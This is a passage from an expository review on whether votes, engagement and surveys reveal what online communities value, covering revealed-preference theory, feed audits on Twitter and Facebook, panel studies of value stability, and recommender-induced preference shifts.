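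The supportive reply has by far the highest average and the lowest Borda count. A comparison records which comment a member prefers but not by how much, so a strong preference in the smaller camp counts the same as a mild one in the larger camp. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This harms the few students who need the grant far more than it benefits the others.

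The Borda order matches the order of average liking when the unmodeled differences between people are independent and have the same distribution for every comment. In general, though, no method can recover the average order from comparisons alone, however many there are. It isn't clear that an analyst should want the average, since a few people with extreme preferences could dominate it, and computing it requires a common scale for different people's feelings. But "this group values support more than humor" could mean that most members do or that the total strength of feeling is greater for support, and pooled votes are poor evidence of total strength.

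The Borda count also depends on which other comments are available. If the only comments are the joke and the supportive reply, the joke wins 60 percent of the time and ranks first. If two factual answers are added, the larger camp ranks them below both original comments, and the smaller camp ranks them between the supportive reply and the joke. The joke still beats every other comment 60 percent of the time. The supportive reply beats the joke 40 percent of the time and each factual answer every time, for an average of 80 percent, so it now ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

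Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of scores for each item instead of a single score. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation that the responses explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined them without labels. A drop like this would be a sign that an analyst was pooling people who wanted different things, but the method would not help with the evenly divided forum, where all the pooled probabilities are 50 percent.

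### When does a group hold a value?

A pattern across groups may not hold among the people in them. To assume that it does is the *ecological fallacy*. Suppose an analyst finds that forums with more parents upvote more of their supportive comments, and concludes that parents value support more than other people do. These invented figures show how she could be wrong:

| | Share of parents | Supportive comments upvoted by parents | By other members | By all members |
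|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 38% |
| Forum 2 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Forum 3 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 72% |

In every forum, parents are less likely than others to upvote supportive comments. Forums with many parents could still give these comments more upvotes, perhaps because more exhausted people ask for help there and everyone responds to that. The same caution applies to Borenstein and colleagues' finding that more religious US states had more talk of tradition on their forums, because religious residents may not have been the ones talking about it.

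A pooled weight may describe none of the members, so the claim that a group holds a value needs a definition. The simplest is that most members hold it. To show this, an analyst needs the spread of individual weights, which can be wide even in groups that people routinely describe as having a culture. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among answers written to express different values. They scored each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. In all five countries, most scores were near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations.

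A group might also hold a value as a norm, meaning that members expect it of one another and object when someone ignores it. For example, members of a bereavement forum may enjoy jokes elsewhere but downvote them there. On this view, the forum values solemnity even if few members value it in the rest of their lives. Votes are quite good evidence of such norms, because members cast them with the forum in mind.

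The two meanings require different evidence. For a norm, an analyst would look at downvotes, complaints and removals, and check whether members who like jokes elsewhere also hold back in the group. For a value that most members share, the analyst would report how many members have a weight of the same sign and how many never voted. Movva and colleagues did something close to this for writing style in Community Alignment, where many annotators had judged enough pairs for their individual weights to be estimated. On average, annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

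## Does engagement show what people value?

Even if an analyst has every member's individual votes and knows exactly which comments each member saw, her weights describe only how people respond to the comments in front of them. To call the weights values, she must also assume that people respond to what they care about. Most social media feeds rest on a similar assumption, because platforms choose what to show by predicting *engagement*, meaning the clicks, votes, replies and viewing times they count as responses to content. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether choices reveal what people want.

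### What a choice reveals

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson set out to explain what people buy without assuming anything about their minds. He assumed only that people choose consistently, so that someone who buys one basket of goods when she could afford another won't buy the other when she could afford the first. Economists came to say that she *reveals* a preference for the first basket. On the strictest version of this view, a preference is just a pattern in choices, so a member who keeps upvoting jokes over advice prefers jokes, and it makes no sense to ask whether she really does.

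Amartya Sen objected that people sometimes choose what they like less. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he used *commitment* to mean choosing something, for example out of duty, that one expects to be worse for oneself than an available alternative. A member who upvotes a dull but careful answer because somebody ought to reward the effort may be acting from commitment. Good manners can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. In one of Sen's later examples, a guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Her choices break Samuelson's rule, even though her liking for apples and her manners stay the same.

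Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), stresses that choices also depend on beliefs. A member may upvote a herbal remedy because she wants sick people to recover and wrongly believes that the remedy works. With better information and the same preferences, she would vote it down. Unlike Sen, Hausman counts commitments as part of a person's preferences, but both treat a choice as evidence about a state of mind rather than as the state of mind itself.

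Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) replies to the point about belief. Thoma grants that economists have to consider people's minds when they describe the options. The member in the example voted for "a remedy that works", because that is how she saw it. Thoma argues that once economists have described the options this way, they can still treat preferences as patterns in choices. This seems right as a defense of economists' models, but it is demanding for anyone who fits attribute weights, because the attribute scorer must then rate comments as members read them. The defense also doesn't show that people choose what is good for them or what they consider important in life.

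*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) keeps choice as the basis for judging people's welfare but allows an analyst to discard choices made under suspect conditions. For example, if an American in London looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, her choice doesn't show that she wanted to be hit. The analyst needs independent evidence that the person misread the situation, and can't discard a choice merely because it seems unwise. If a member upvotes insults at two in the morning and downvotes them at noon, and there is no independent evidence that either set of votes was a mistake, the method doesn't rank either option above the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the votes alone can't show which set to trust.

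### The trouble with asking

Surveys can also mislead, because people may give the answer that makes them look good. This would do little harm to comparisons between groups if it affected every group equally, but the answer that looks good differs between groups. Members of a religious forum may exaggerate how much they give to charity, and members of a comedy forum may claim to be harder to offend than they are.

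Survey questions are also often hypothetical. Someone can say she wants more long reports on local government without having to give up any jokes to get them. People also may not know why they choose as they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which passersby picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favored the pair on the far right by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

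In a paper proposing recommender systems built on language models, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) use *considered preferences* to mean the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. A hurried survey answer is a poor substitute for these preferences. Nobody can observe them, so surveys and votes are both indirect evidence. Lazar and colleagues still give a good reason to ask people, which is that clicks can't express some values. For example, someone may want public debate to support democracy, but she can't express that by voting on any single post.

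### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy could misjudge what they want by studying their behavior. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

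In their model, two systems share control of a person browsing a feed. The reflective system ("system 2") decides whether to open the app, and it gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it remains interested with probability $q$. The impulsive system ("system 1") reacts only to the current item. With probability $p$, the item appeals to it and the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's *moreishness*. If $W$ is what she could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes, then on average

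$$\text{welfare} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A user views $1/(1-q)$ items while she is still interested and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. She then views another $p/(1-p)$ items on impulse, which give her no value, so she loses $W$ on each. If the total is negative, her reflective system predicts this and she stays away.

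For example, let $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, and compare three feeds:

| | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Feed that stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Feed that is harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from five items to eight, but one raises her welfare and the other cuts it by more than half. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the third feed more moreish, visits grow to ten items and her welfare falls to zero when $p$ reaches 0.83. Beyond that, she quits the platform. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

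Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. An increase in engagement can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in welfare. If $\bar v = 2 + p$ and $q$ stays at 0.8, welfare and engagement rise together until $p$ is about 0.55. After that, welfare falls while visits keep getting longer, reaching 14.5 items when $p$ is about 0.90 and welfare is back to zero.

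The model treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones, a normative assumption that behavior can't confirm. This is reasonable for someone who regrets losing an evening to videos, but less convincing for someone who loves silly jokes and feels she ought to prefer the news. The model also assumes that the reflective system predicts its own welfare correctly, and the stockings study gives some reason to doubt that.

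### Angry tweets that readers did not want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part up to four times. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would show. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from.

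The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. These SDs measure how much users' averages varied in the chronological feed. The differences look smaller on the original scales. Average anger was 0.19 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of tweets hostile to the other side was about 11.6 percent, compared with about 8.5 percent in the chronological feed. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets (0.17 SD).

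The researchers then asked whether participants wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter:

| | Chronological feed | Engagement-based feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: not wanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: not wanted | 16% | 22% |

Across all tweets, the algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed, a statistically significant difference. It did worse only on political tweets, and the ones it picked were also much angrier (0.75 SD). Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want in general, but a poor one for political content. If an analyst used engagement to compare a politics forum with a gardening forum, it would probably work better for the gardening forum.

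The audit compared two feeds without tracking how each participant responded to each tweet, so it is indirect evidence about behavior. Milli and colleagues take the engagement-based feed to reflect revealed preferences because Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with it. But the feed may also have reflected other things. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the engagement-based feeds, or roughly one in twelve, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

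People's stated preferences were also biased. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the ten tweets each participant rated most highly, the feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side became rarer, while hostility toward the other side stayed about as common. People who dislike political anger may mostly dislike it when it is aimed at them. A feed built from survey answers could therefore be both calmer and more one-sided.

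### Quick choices and slow ones

If impulse is what separates behavior from preference, the gap should be wider when people choose quickly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with people's tendency to favor their own group. They write the chance that someone clicks on a post as

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-bg)}},$$

where $u$ is how much she wants to see the post, $g$ is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is her bias, which they expect to be larger when she decides quickly. Suppose she wants to see two posts equally, with $u = 1$. She clicks on the one from her own group with probability 0.73. For the other post, the probability is 0.71 if $b = 0.1$ and 0.62 if $b = 0.5$.

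When she doesn't want to see a post from the other group ($u$ is negative), a larger $b$ makes her *more* likely to click on it. Whether $u$ is positive or negative, the bias pulls her toward even odds, just as extra choice noise would. The formula describes equally well someone who avoids the other group's posts and someone who pays less attention to their merits.

In their first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that signal race and gender, so the names were unrelated to the films. To vary time pressure, they gave some participants five minutes and a fast countdown clock, and gave others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points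 for those with more time.

This result fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1.4-point effect was only marginally significant, and if both estimates are about equally precise, the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the effect was 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 points for the others. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the theory predicts the opposite order.

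Agan and colleagues also trained ranking algorithms on the choices from each condition. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. In the second experiment, the differences were 3.3 and 1.9 places. The researchers point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can make a small bias easier to detect. It can also turn a chance pattern in its training data into a consistent ranking, and testing that ranking on new people would not expose the error. This makes the second experiment's rankings hard to interpret.

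The researchers then compared two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. "People You May Know" suggests new friends, and users in a separate survey of 300 said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about responding to a post. In the United States, 662 participants shared their screens with an interviewer and rated how much they wanted to see posts from among the first 60 in their News Feeds. Among posts that participants rated equally, those from friends of their own race appeared 1.2 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in friend suggestions for 436 of the participants, and their data rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 places.

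They repeated the audit with 200 participants in India, defining groups by religion. Posts by friends of the same religion (Hindu or Muslim) appeared 1.1 places higher in the News Feed than equally wanted posts by other friends. They again detected no bias in the friend suggestions, but because there were fewer participants, they couldn't rule out a difference of up to about 0.8 places.

The pattern is what Agan and colleagues predicted, and it appeared in two countries with very different social divisions. But the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how quickly people respond, as the researchers acknowledge. The survey also asked participants how much they wanted to see each post, but how *familiar* each suggested friend was, which is not a preference. Friends of one's own race may also be closer friends on average. The News Feed result held when the researchers accounted for family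 members, but closeness among friends is harder to rule out as an explanation.

A smaller part of the American study compares stated preferences with behavior more directly. Of the ten posts participants most wanted to see, 45 percent came from friends of their own race, compared with 51 percent of the first ten posts in their News Feed and 60 percent of the ten posts they had most recently liked, reacted to or commented on. An analyst who used only the last figure would conclude that people wanted to see posts from friends of their own race much more than they said they did.

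The feed itself is a more plausible explanation for the gap than participants hiding a preference for their own race. People can react only to posts they see, and the algorithm had already put more own-group posts near the top, which may have raised the 60 percent figure. Hiding seems unlikely to explain the gap because participants did not know the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it.

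The Facebook study found that a feed following people's stated preferences would show them more from other racial or religious groups than the News Feed does, whereas in the Twitter study such a feed showed them less from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, slowing people down would bring their behavior closer to their stated preferences without making them more open to the other side.

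### What people choose when they curate a feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares what Americans aged 19 to 24 engage with and what they say they want to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. This is better than an ordinary survey question because giving a coin to one post leaves fewer for the others. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable news sources than to unreliable ones, but did not respond to reliable sources any more often.

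The researchers mainly wanted to know how people explain such a gap, so they screened out the four people who didn't show one. The final sample of 20 therefore can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who responded to a low-quality post and then gave that kind of content one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts would be 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin is weak evidence of rejecting it.

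In follow-up interviews, each participant built a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The feeds resembled a popularity ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put accurate and balanced posts near the top, although some also kept a few entertaining ones. Choosing for somebody else reduces the pressure to look good, as Kim and colleagues intended. But it also measures what people want others to read, which may include more fact-checks than they would read themselves.

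Four participants built feeds that looked like the popularity ranking. Two did so on purpose because they thought, as a company would, that the aim was to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy content but didn't know which sources were reliable. These two participants' choices illustrate Hausman's point about belief, because they valued accuracy but their feeds didn't reflect it.

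Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ranked people's Twitter/X feeds by Schwartz's values. In the original feeds, the posts most strongly expressed hedonism and stimulation. When people weighted the values themselves, posts about the welfare of others and about openness to change increased the most. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, and the researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

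That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test. In the main task, participants saw both versions of their feed and identified the one that followed their settings. They succeeded 73 percent of the time when they had changed one value and about 62 percent of the time when they had changed several, but they did not have to say which feed they would rather read. A ranking by values alone also ignores whether a post is interesting, well written or by a close friend, so we expect it to differ from any ordinary feed. And every post in the experiment had already passed through Twitter's algorithm.

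The study is more informative about the link between what people want in a feed and what they value in life. Among the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 values, the weights each person chose correlated with their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire at 0.39 on average, and the correlation was positive for 94 percent of them. The average may be somewhat too high, since participants filled in the questionnaire just before they set the weights and may have tried to be consistent. Even at 0.39, questionnaire answers account for only about 15 percent of the variation in the weights a person chooses. Weights inferred from quick votes are unlikely to match the questionnaire more closely, since these participants could read a definition of each value and set its weight by hand.

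### When one group responds more automatically

Any gap between behavior and values probably differs between groups, which makes it a bigger problem for comparisons. One forum's members may vote on their phones while waiting for a bus, and another's may read long threads at a desk. A site that shows reaction buttons under every comment encourages quicker responses than one that hides voting behind a menu.

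Take two invented forums whose members have identical tastes. When they stop to think, members of both slightly dislike angry comments, with a weight of −0.5. On impulse, they are strongly drawn to anger, with a weight of 2. The forums differ only in how often members vote on impulse:

| | Votes cast on impulse | Chance that a comment one point angrier wins | Fitted weight on anger |
|---|---|---|---|
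| Forum read at a desk | 20% | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| Forum read on phones | 80% | 0.78 | 1.27 |

An analyst would wrongly report that one community is indifferent to anger and the other values it highly. Dividing one weight by another may not remove this error, because impulse can affect attributes unequally, for example by raising the weight on anger, leaving the weight on humor unchanged and lowering the weight on accuracy.

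The Twitter audit contains weak evidence of such a difference between real groups. Among left-leaning users, 34 percent of the political tweets in the chronological feed were hostile to the other side, compared with 43 percent in the engagement-based feed. Among right-leaning users, the figures were 45 and 48 percent. Engagement-based ranking therefore made the two groups' feeds more similar in hostility than the chronological feeds of accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues did not set out to test this difference, and only 188 participants leaned right, so it may be due to chance. It could also reflect which tweets were available to each group.

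Agan and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how much impulse affects engagement. Platforms record several kinds of response, and some take more thought than others. In a survey of 576 adults, they found large differences in how carefully people said they considered various online actions. When a bias is stronger in quick actions than in slow ones, an analyst can extend the trend to estimate what people would do if they thought about every response.

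Suppose members of a forum rate lingering on a comment at 0.8 for automaticity and saving it at 0.4, where 0 means fully deliberate. If the weight on anger is 1.2 for lingering and 0.6 for saving, a straight line through the two points reaches zero at full deliberation, and the attraction to anger appears entirely impulsive. In another forum with the same automaticity ratings, the weights might be 1.2 and 1.0. The line through these points reaches 0.8 at full deliberation, so these members seem to want angry comments even on reflection. An analyst who looked only at lingering would find no difference between the forums.

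The method requires that the two actions differ only in how much thought they take and have about the same amount of noise. It is hard to find two buttons on a website that meet both conditions. For example, people may save an angry comment because they agree with it, plan to answer it, or want to report it to a moderator.

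## Are the inferred weights stable over time and across situations?

If a forum's members vote on impulse at night and more thoughtfully at noon, their votes will imply two different weights on anger in a single day. Values are lasting by definition, so anyone who calls a weight a value has to show that it would be about the same next month and in other kinds of thread. If it isn't, the members' values may have changed, but so may something else, such as how carefully they vote.

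### Four reasons a weight can move

Suppose the advice community's inferred weight on supportiveness falls from 1.0 in January to 0.5 in June. The drop may be sampling error. With 50 pairs of comments from each month, and a typical difference of one point of supportiveness between the comments in a pair, chance alone could produce a difference in weight of up to about 0.8. With 1,000 pairs a month, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.18.

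The membership may also have changed. Say the January members still have a weight of 1.0, but newcomers with a weight of 0.2 cast 60 percent of the June votes. A comment that is one point more supportive then wins a vote with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.731 + 0.6 \times 0.550 = 0.62,$$

which gives a pooled weight of 0.50, although nobody has changed. An analyst with individual records can check for this by fitting both months' weights to the same people.

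A change in the platform or the scorer can have the same effect. A new layout that encourages hasty voting shrinks all the weights. A new version of the scorer that spreads the same comments' scores over twice as many points halves the weight. Scoring both months' comments with one version solves the second problem, but a fixed scorer can go out of date. In the comedy forum, "congratulations on the boat" stopped being supportive once the member lost his savings, but a fixed scorer would still count it as supportive. The analyst therefore also needs members to rate a sample of comments from each period.

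If none of these explanations accounts for the drop, a real change in values becomes more likely. Changes in the other values offer a further check. *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which a rise in one value came with slight rises in compatible values and falls in conflicting ones. If members now care more about tradition, their weight on conformity should also rise a little, and their weight on hedonism should fall. There is no particular reason to expect a faulty tradition scorer to produce that pattern.

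Analysts can also run the tests of measurement invariance described earlier with periods in place of groups. If the intercept for shares jumps between January and June while those for votes and replies stay the same, the cause is more likely a new share button than a change in values. Passing the test shows that scores from two dates can be compared, but the scores may still be unstable. In *Development and validation of the short form of the Parker personality measure* (2025), 202 people answered a personality questionnaire twice. The model fitted about equally well at every level of invariance, with a CFI between 0.960 and 0.965, but the agreement between people's two scores ranged from only 0.49 to 0.76 across the five traits.

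### PrefPalette on later votes

Li and colleagues trained PrefPalette on votes from 2022 and then tested it on votes from January 2023. They did the same with the simpler models they had compared it with:

| | Accuracy on 2022 votes | Accuracy on January 2023 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on posts, comments and votes | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| The same, with time of posting | 83.7% | 68.0% |
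| Attribute scores added as text | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

PrefPalette lost 15.6 points, or nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Li and colleagues call this strong performance on new data and credit the attributes with making the model more robust over time. The table shows strong performance only in comparison with the other models. It hardly supports the claim about the attributes, because the model with time of posting but no attributes lost 15.7 points. Knowing the time of posting made far more difference than the attributes did.

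It is tempting to conclude that the communities' weights moved, but accuracy also depends on which comments people post. Suppose a model always picks the funnier of two comments, and the two always differ by the same amount:

| | True humor weight | Difference in humor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 | 2 points | 88% |
| 2023, same weight | 1.0 | 0.5 points | 62% |
| 2023, lower weight | 0.5 | 4 points | 88% |

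In the middle row, accuracy falls sharply even though members care about humor as much as before. In the last row, they care half as much, but accuracy stays the same. We therefore can't use accuracy alone to tell whether the weight has changed.

PrefPalette could lose accuracy for many reasons other than a change in values, because most of its accuracy came from the text and the time of posting. The model may have learned which news stories and running jokes were popular in 2022. Votes on the January 2023 comments may also have still been arriving, since Li and colleagues collected their data that month. Either explanation seems more plausible than a large change in the values of 45 communities within a month.

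To find out whether the weights changed, researchers would have to refit them to the later votes. Running the trained model on new comments isn't enough, because PrefPalette's importance scores are averages over comments. If people post more about their families in January, the score for tradition could rise even though the model is the same and nobody has voted yet.

It is also unclear how much the importance scores would vary if Li and colleagues retrained the model on the same data. They trained it three times from different random starting points and reported the spread in accuracy, about 0.2 points on average, but they didn't report the spread in importance scores across training runs or across periods. The small spread in accuracy doesn't show how much the importance scores vary.

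### How stable are people's own values?

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, show roughly how fast a weight should change if it measures values. Psychologists usually report the correlation between people's scores at two dates, which is high if those who cared most about a value at the first date still care most about it at the second.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite average correlations of 0.75 between measurements of the same people's values taken six weeks apart, and 0.56 between those taken one to two years apart. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart, and found average correlations of 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. *Stability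 and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years. Teenagers' values are therefore less stable, which matters for forums with young members.

These correlations reflect both real change and noise in people's answers, but a long series of surveys can help separate the two. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys from 2008 to 2020. Averaged over nine values, the correlation was about 0.54 for surveys one year apart, 0.53 for surveys three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. The small drop between one and three years suggests that the one-year correlation is low mainly because of noise, not because values change quickly.

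We can make this more exact by assuming that a person's underlying level changes at a steady rate. The correlation after $t$ years is then

$$r(t) = R\,s^t,$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the answers and $s$ is the correlation between people's underlying levels one year apart. Fitting the one-year and twelve-year figures gives $s \approx 0.98$ and $R \approx 0.55$, and the formula then predicts 0.52 for three years, close to the observed 0.53. On this rough estimate, people's underlying values correlate at about 0.80 over twelve years, and most of what looks like change from one survey to the next is noise. The estimate may be somewhat high for the Dutch population, because only 24 percent of the original sample answered all seven surveys, and those who did were older than average.

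The German study *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tracked 242 peace activists and sympathizers for 18 years. Differences between people accounted for 55 to 58 percent of the variation in four broad groups of values, with confidence intervals between 49 and 63 percent. The researchers attribute the rest to change within people and conclude that values keep developing in adulthood. But the rest also includes noise, and individual trends over time explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variation.

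The Dutch panel also shows how a group's values can change even when its members' values don't. Younger generations rated hedonism higher than older ones, but no generation's rating changed over the twelve years. As younger people replace older ones, the average rating rises. Turnover in a forum's membership can shift its average in the same way within a few months.

Even good panel data can't fully separate the effects of aging, generation and current events. A person's age is the survey date minus her date of birth, so a steady trend can be divided among the three in many ways. Smallenbroek and Stanciu left out the 2020 survey because they couldn't distinguish the effects of the pandemic from those of aging and generation. Forum data have the same problem, since how long someone has been a member is today's date minus the date she joined.

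If a forum's inferred weight halves between January and June, a change in its adult members' basic values is usually the least likely of the four explanations. The panels are weaker evidence about narrow tastes, such as a liking for sarcasm, which may change much faster than Schwartz's values.

### Do people make up their preferences when asked?

In the panel studies, researchers ask the same question in the same way each time. When the question changes, people's answers can change a great deal. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had.

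In one of the experiments, players in a Las Vegas casino compared two bets. One offered 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 to lose 24. The other offered 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 percent of the prices were higher for the bet with the big prize. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the other one. According to Slovic, naming a price in chips draws attention to the number of chips one could win, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

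Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a related effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive, a task called *matching*. If someone wrote that the program that saved more lives would be equally attractive at $40 million, we can infer that she would reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4 percent of the choices inferred this way favored that program.

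The researchers called this the *prominence effect*, in which the more important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that its weight in ratings falls between the two. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the important attribute gains weight when the task is to tell options apart and loses it when the task is to make them equal. If so, the ratio of a forum's weights might change as soon as the forum replaced its upvote button with a five-star rating, even though the ratio was supposed to be the safest thing to compare because choice noise cancels out of it.

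The method also affects how consistent people's answers are. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people about Schwartz's ten values twice within minutes, so their values were unlikely to have changed. Some people ranked all ten values, while others picked the most and least important from short lists. Picking from lists gave more repeatable results.

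It is uncertain how far these results apply to votes. Slovic limits his conclusion to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments, whereas a regular reader of a comedy forum has judged thousands of jokes. Economists also eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Forum members vote repeatedly, but nobody penalizes them for inconsistent votes.

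Someone who believes in lasting values can accept all these experiments. On this view, people have stable general priorities, and each task determines how strongly those priorities affect the answer. We could write the weight on attribute $k$ in task $j$ as

$$w_{kj} = c_{kj}\,v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is how much a person cares about $k$ and $c_{kj}$ is how much the task brings it into play. A person may care about lives and money to the same degree all day and still trade them off differently when choosing and when matching. Simon et al. (2008) offer some support. They found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. That suggests there is something fairly stable to return to.

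This reply seems right to us, but it can't be tested if $c_{kj}$ can be anything, because a stable value is then compatible with any set of weights. It becomes testable if $c_{kj}$ is about the same for everyone doing a task, because people who care more about tradition should then have higher tradition weights than others in every task, even if the average weight differs between tasks. The reply also implies that a weight from one kind of vote doesn't measure $v_k$ alone. PrefPalette builds on the same research, but its importance scores describe a community's typical response to one year's mix of threads, which could differ from its response to another mix.

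### When the recommender changes what it measures

A platform that uses inferred weights to choose what people see may also change what they like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to change users' preferences, because some are easier to satisfy than others. If a site has far more jokes than good advice, users who learn to prefer jokes will click more.

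Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences change with the items they see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove nearly all of them toward the same preference. One that optimized only for the next click did this too, though less strongly. Under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

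They also proposed a measure of the recommender's influence. If $x_t$ is the item a user picks at time $t$, $u_t$ is her preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ is what her preferences would have been without it, the measure is the expected value of

$$\sum_t \left(x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}\right).$$

For example, if her humor weight is 0.8 when it would otherwise have been 0.5, picking a joke with a humor level of 2 adds $2 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.6$. Nobody can observe $u_t^{\text{nat}}$, so the researchers trained a model on past choices to estimate it. The model needs an assumption about how choices depend on preferences, and the researchers tested the model only on simulated users. They wrote that nobody had yet measured the extent of harmful influence in practice.

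The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, published a year later, found some evidence that real people felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm had picked. But this was an immediate reaction to a few tweets and may have faded as quickly as the shifts Simon et al. observed.

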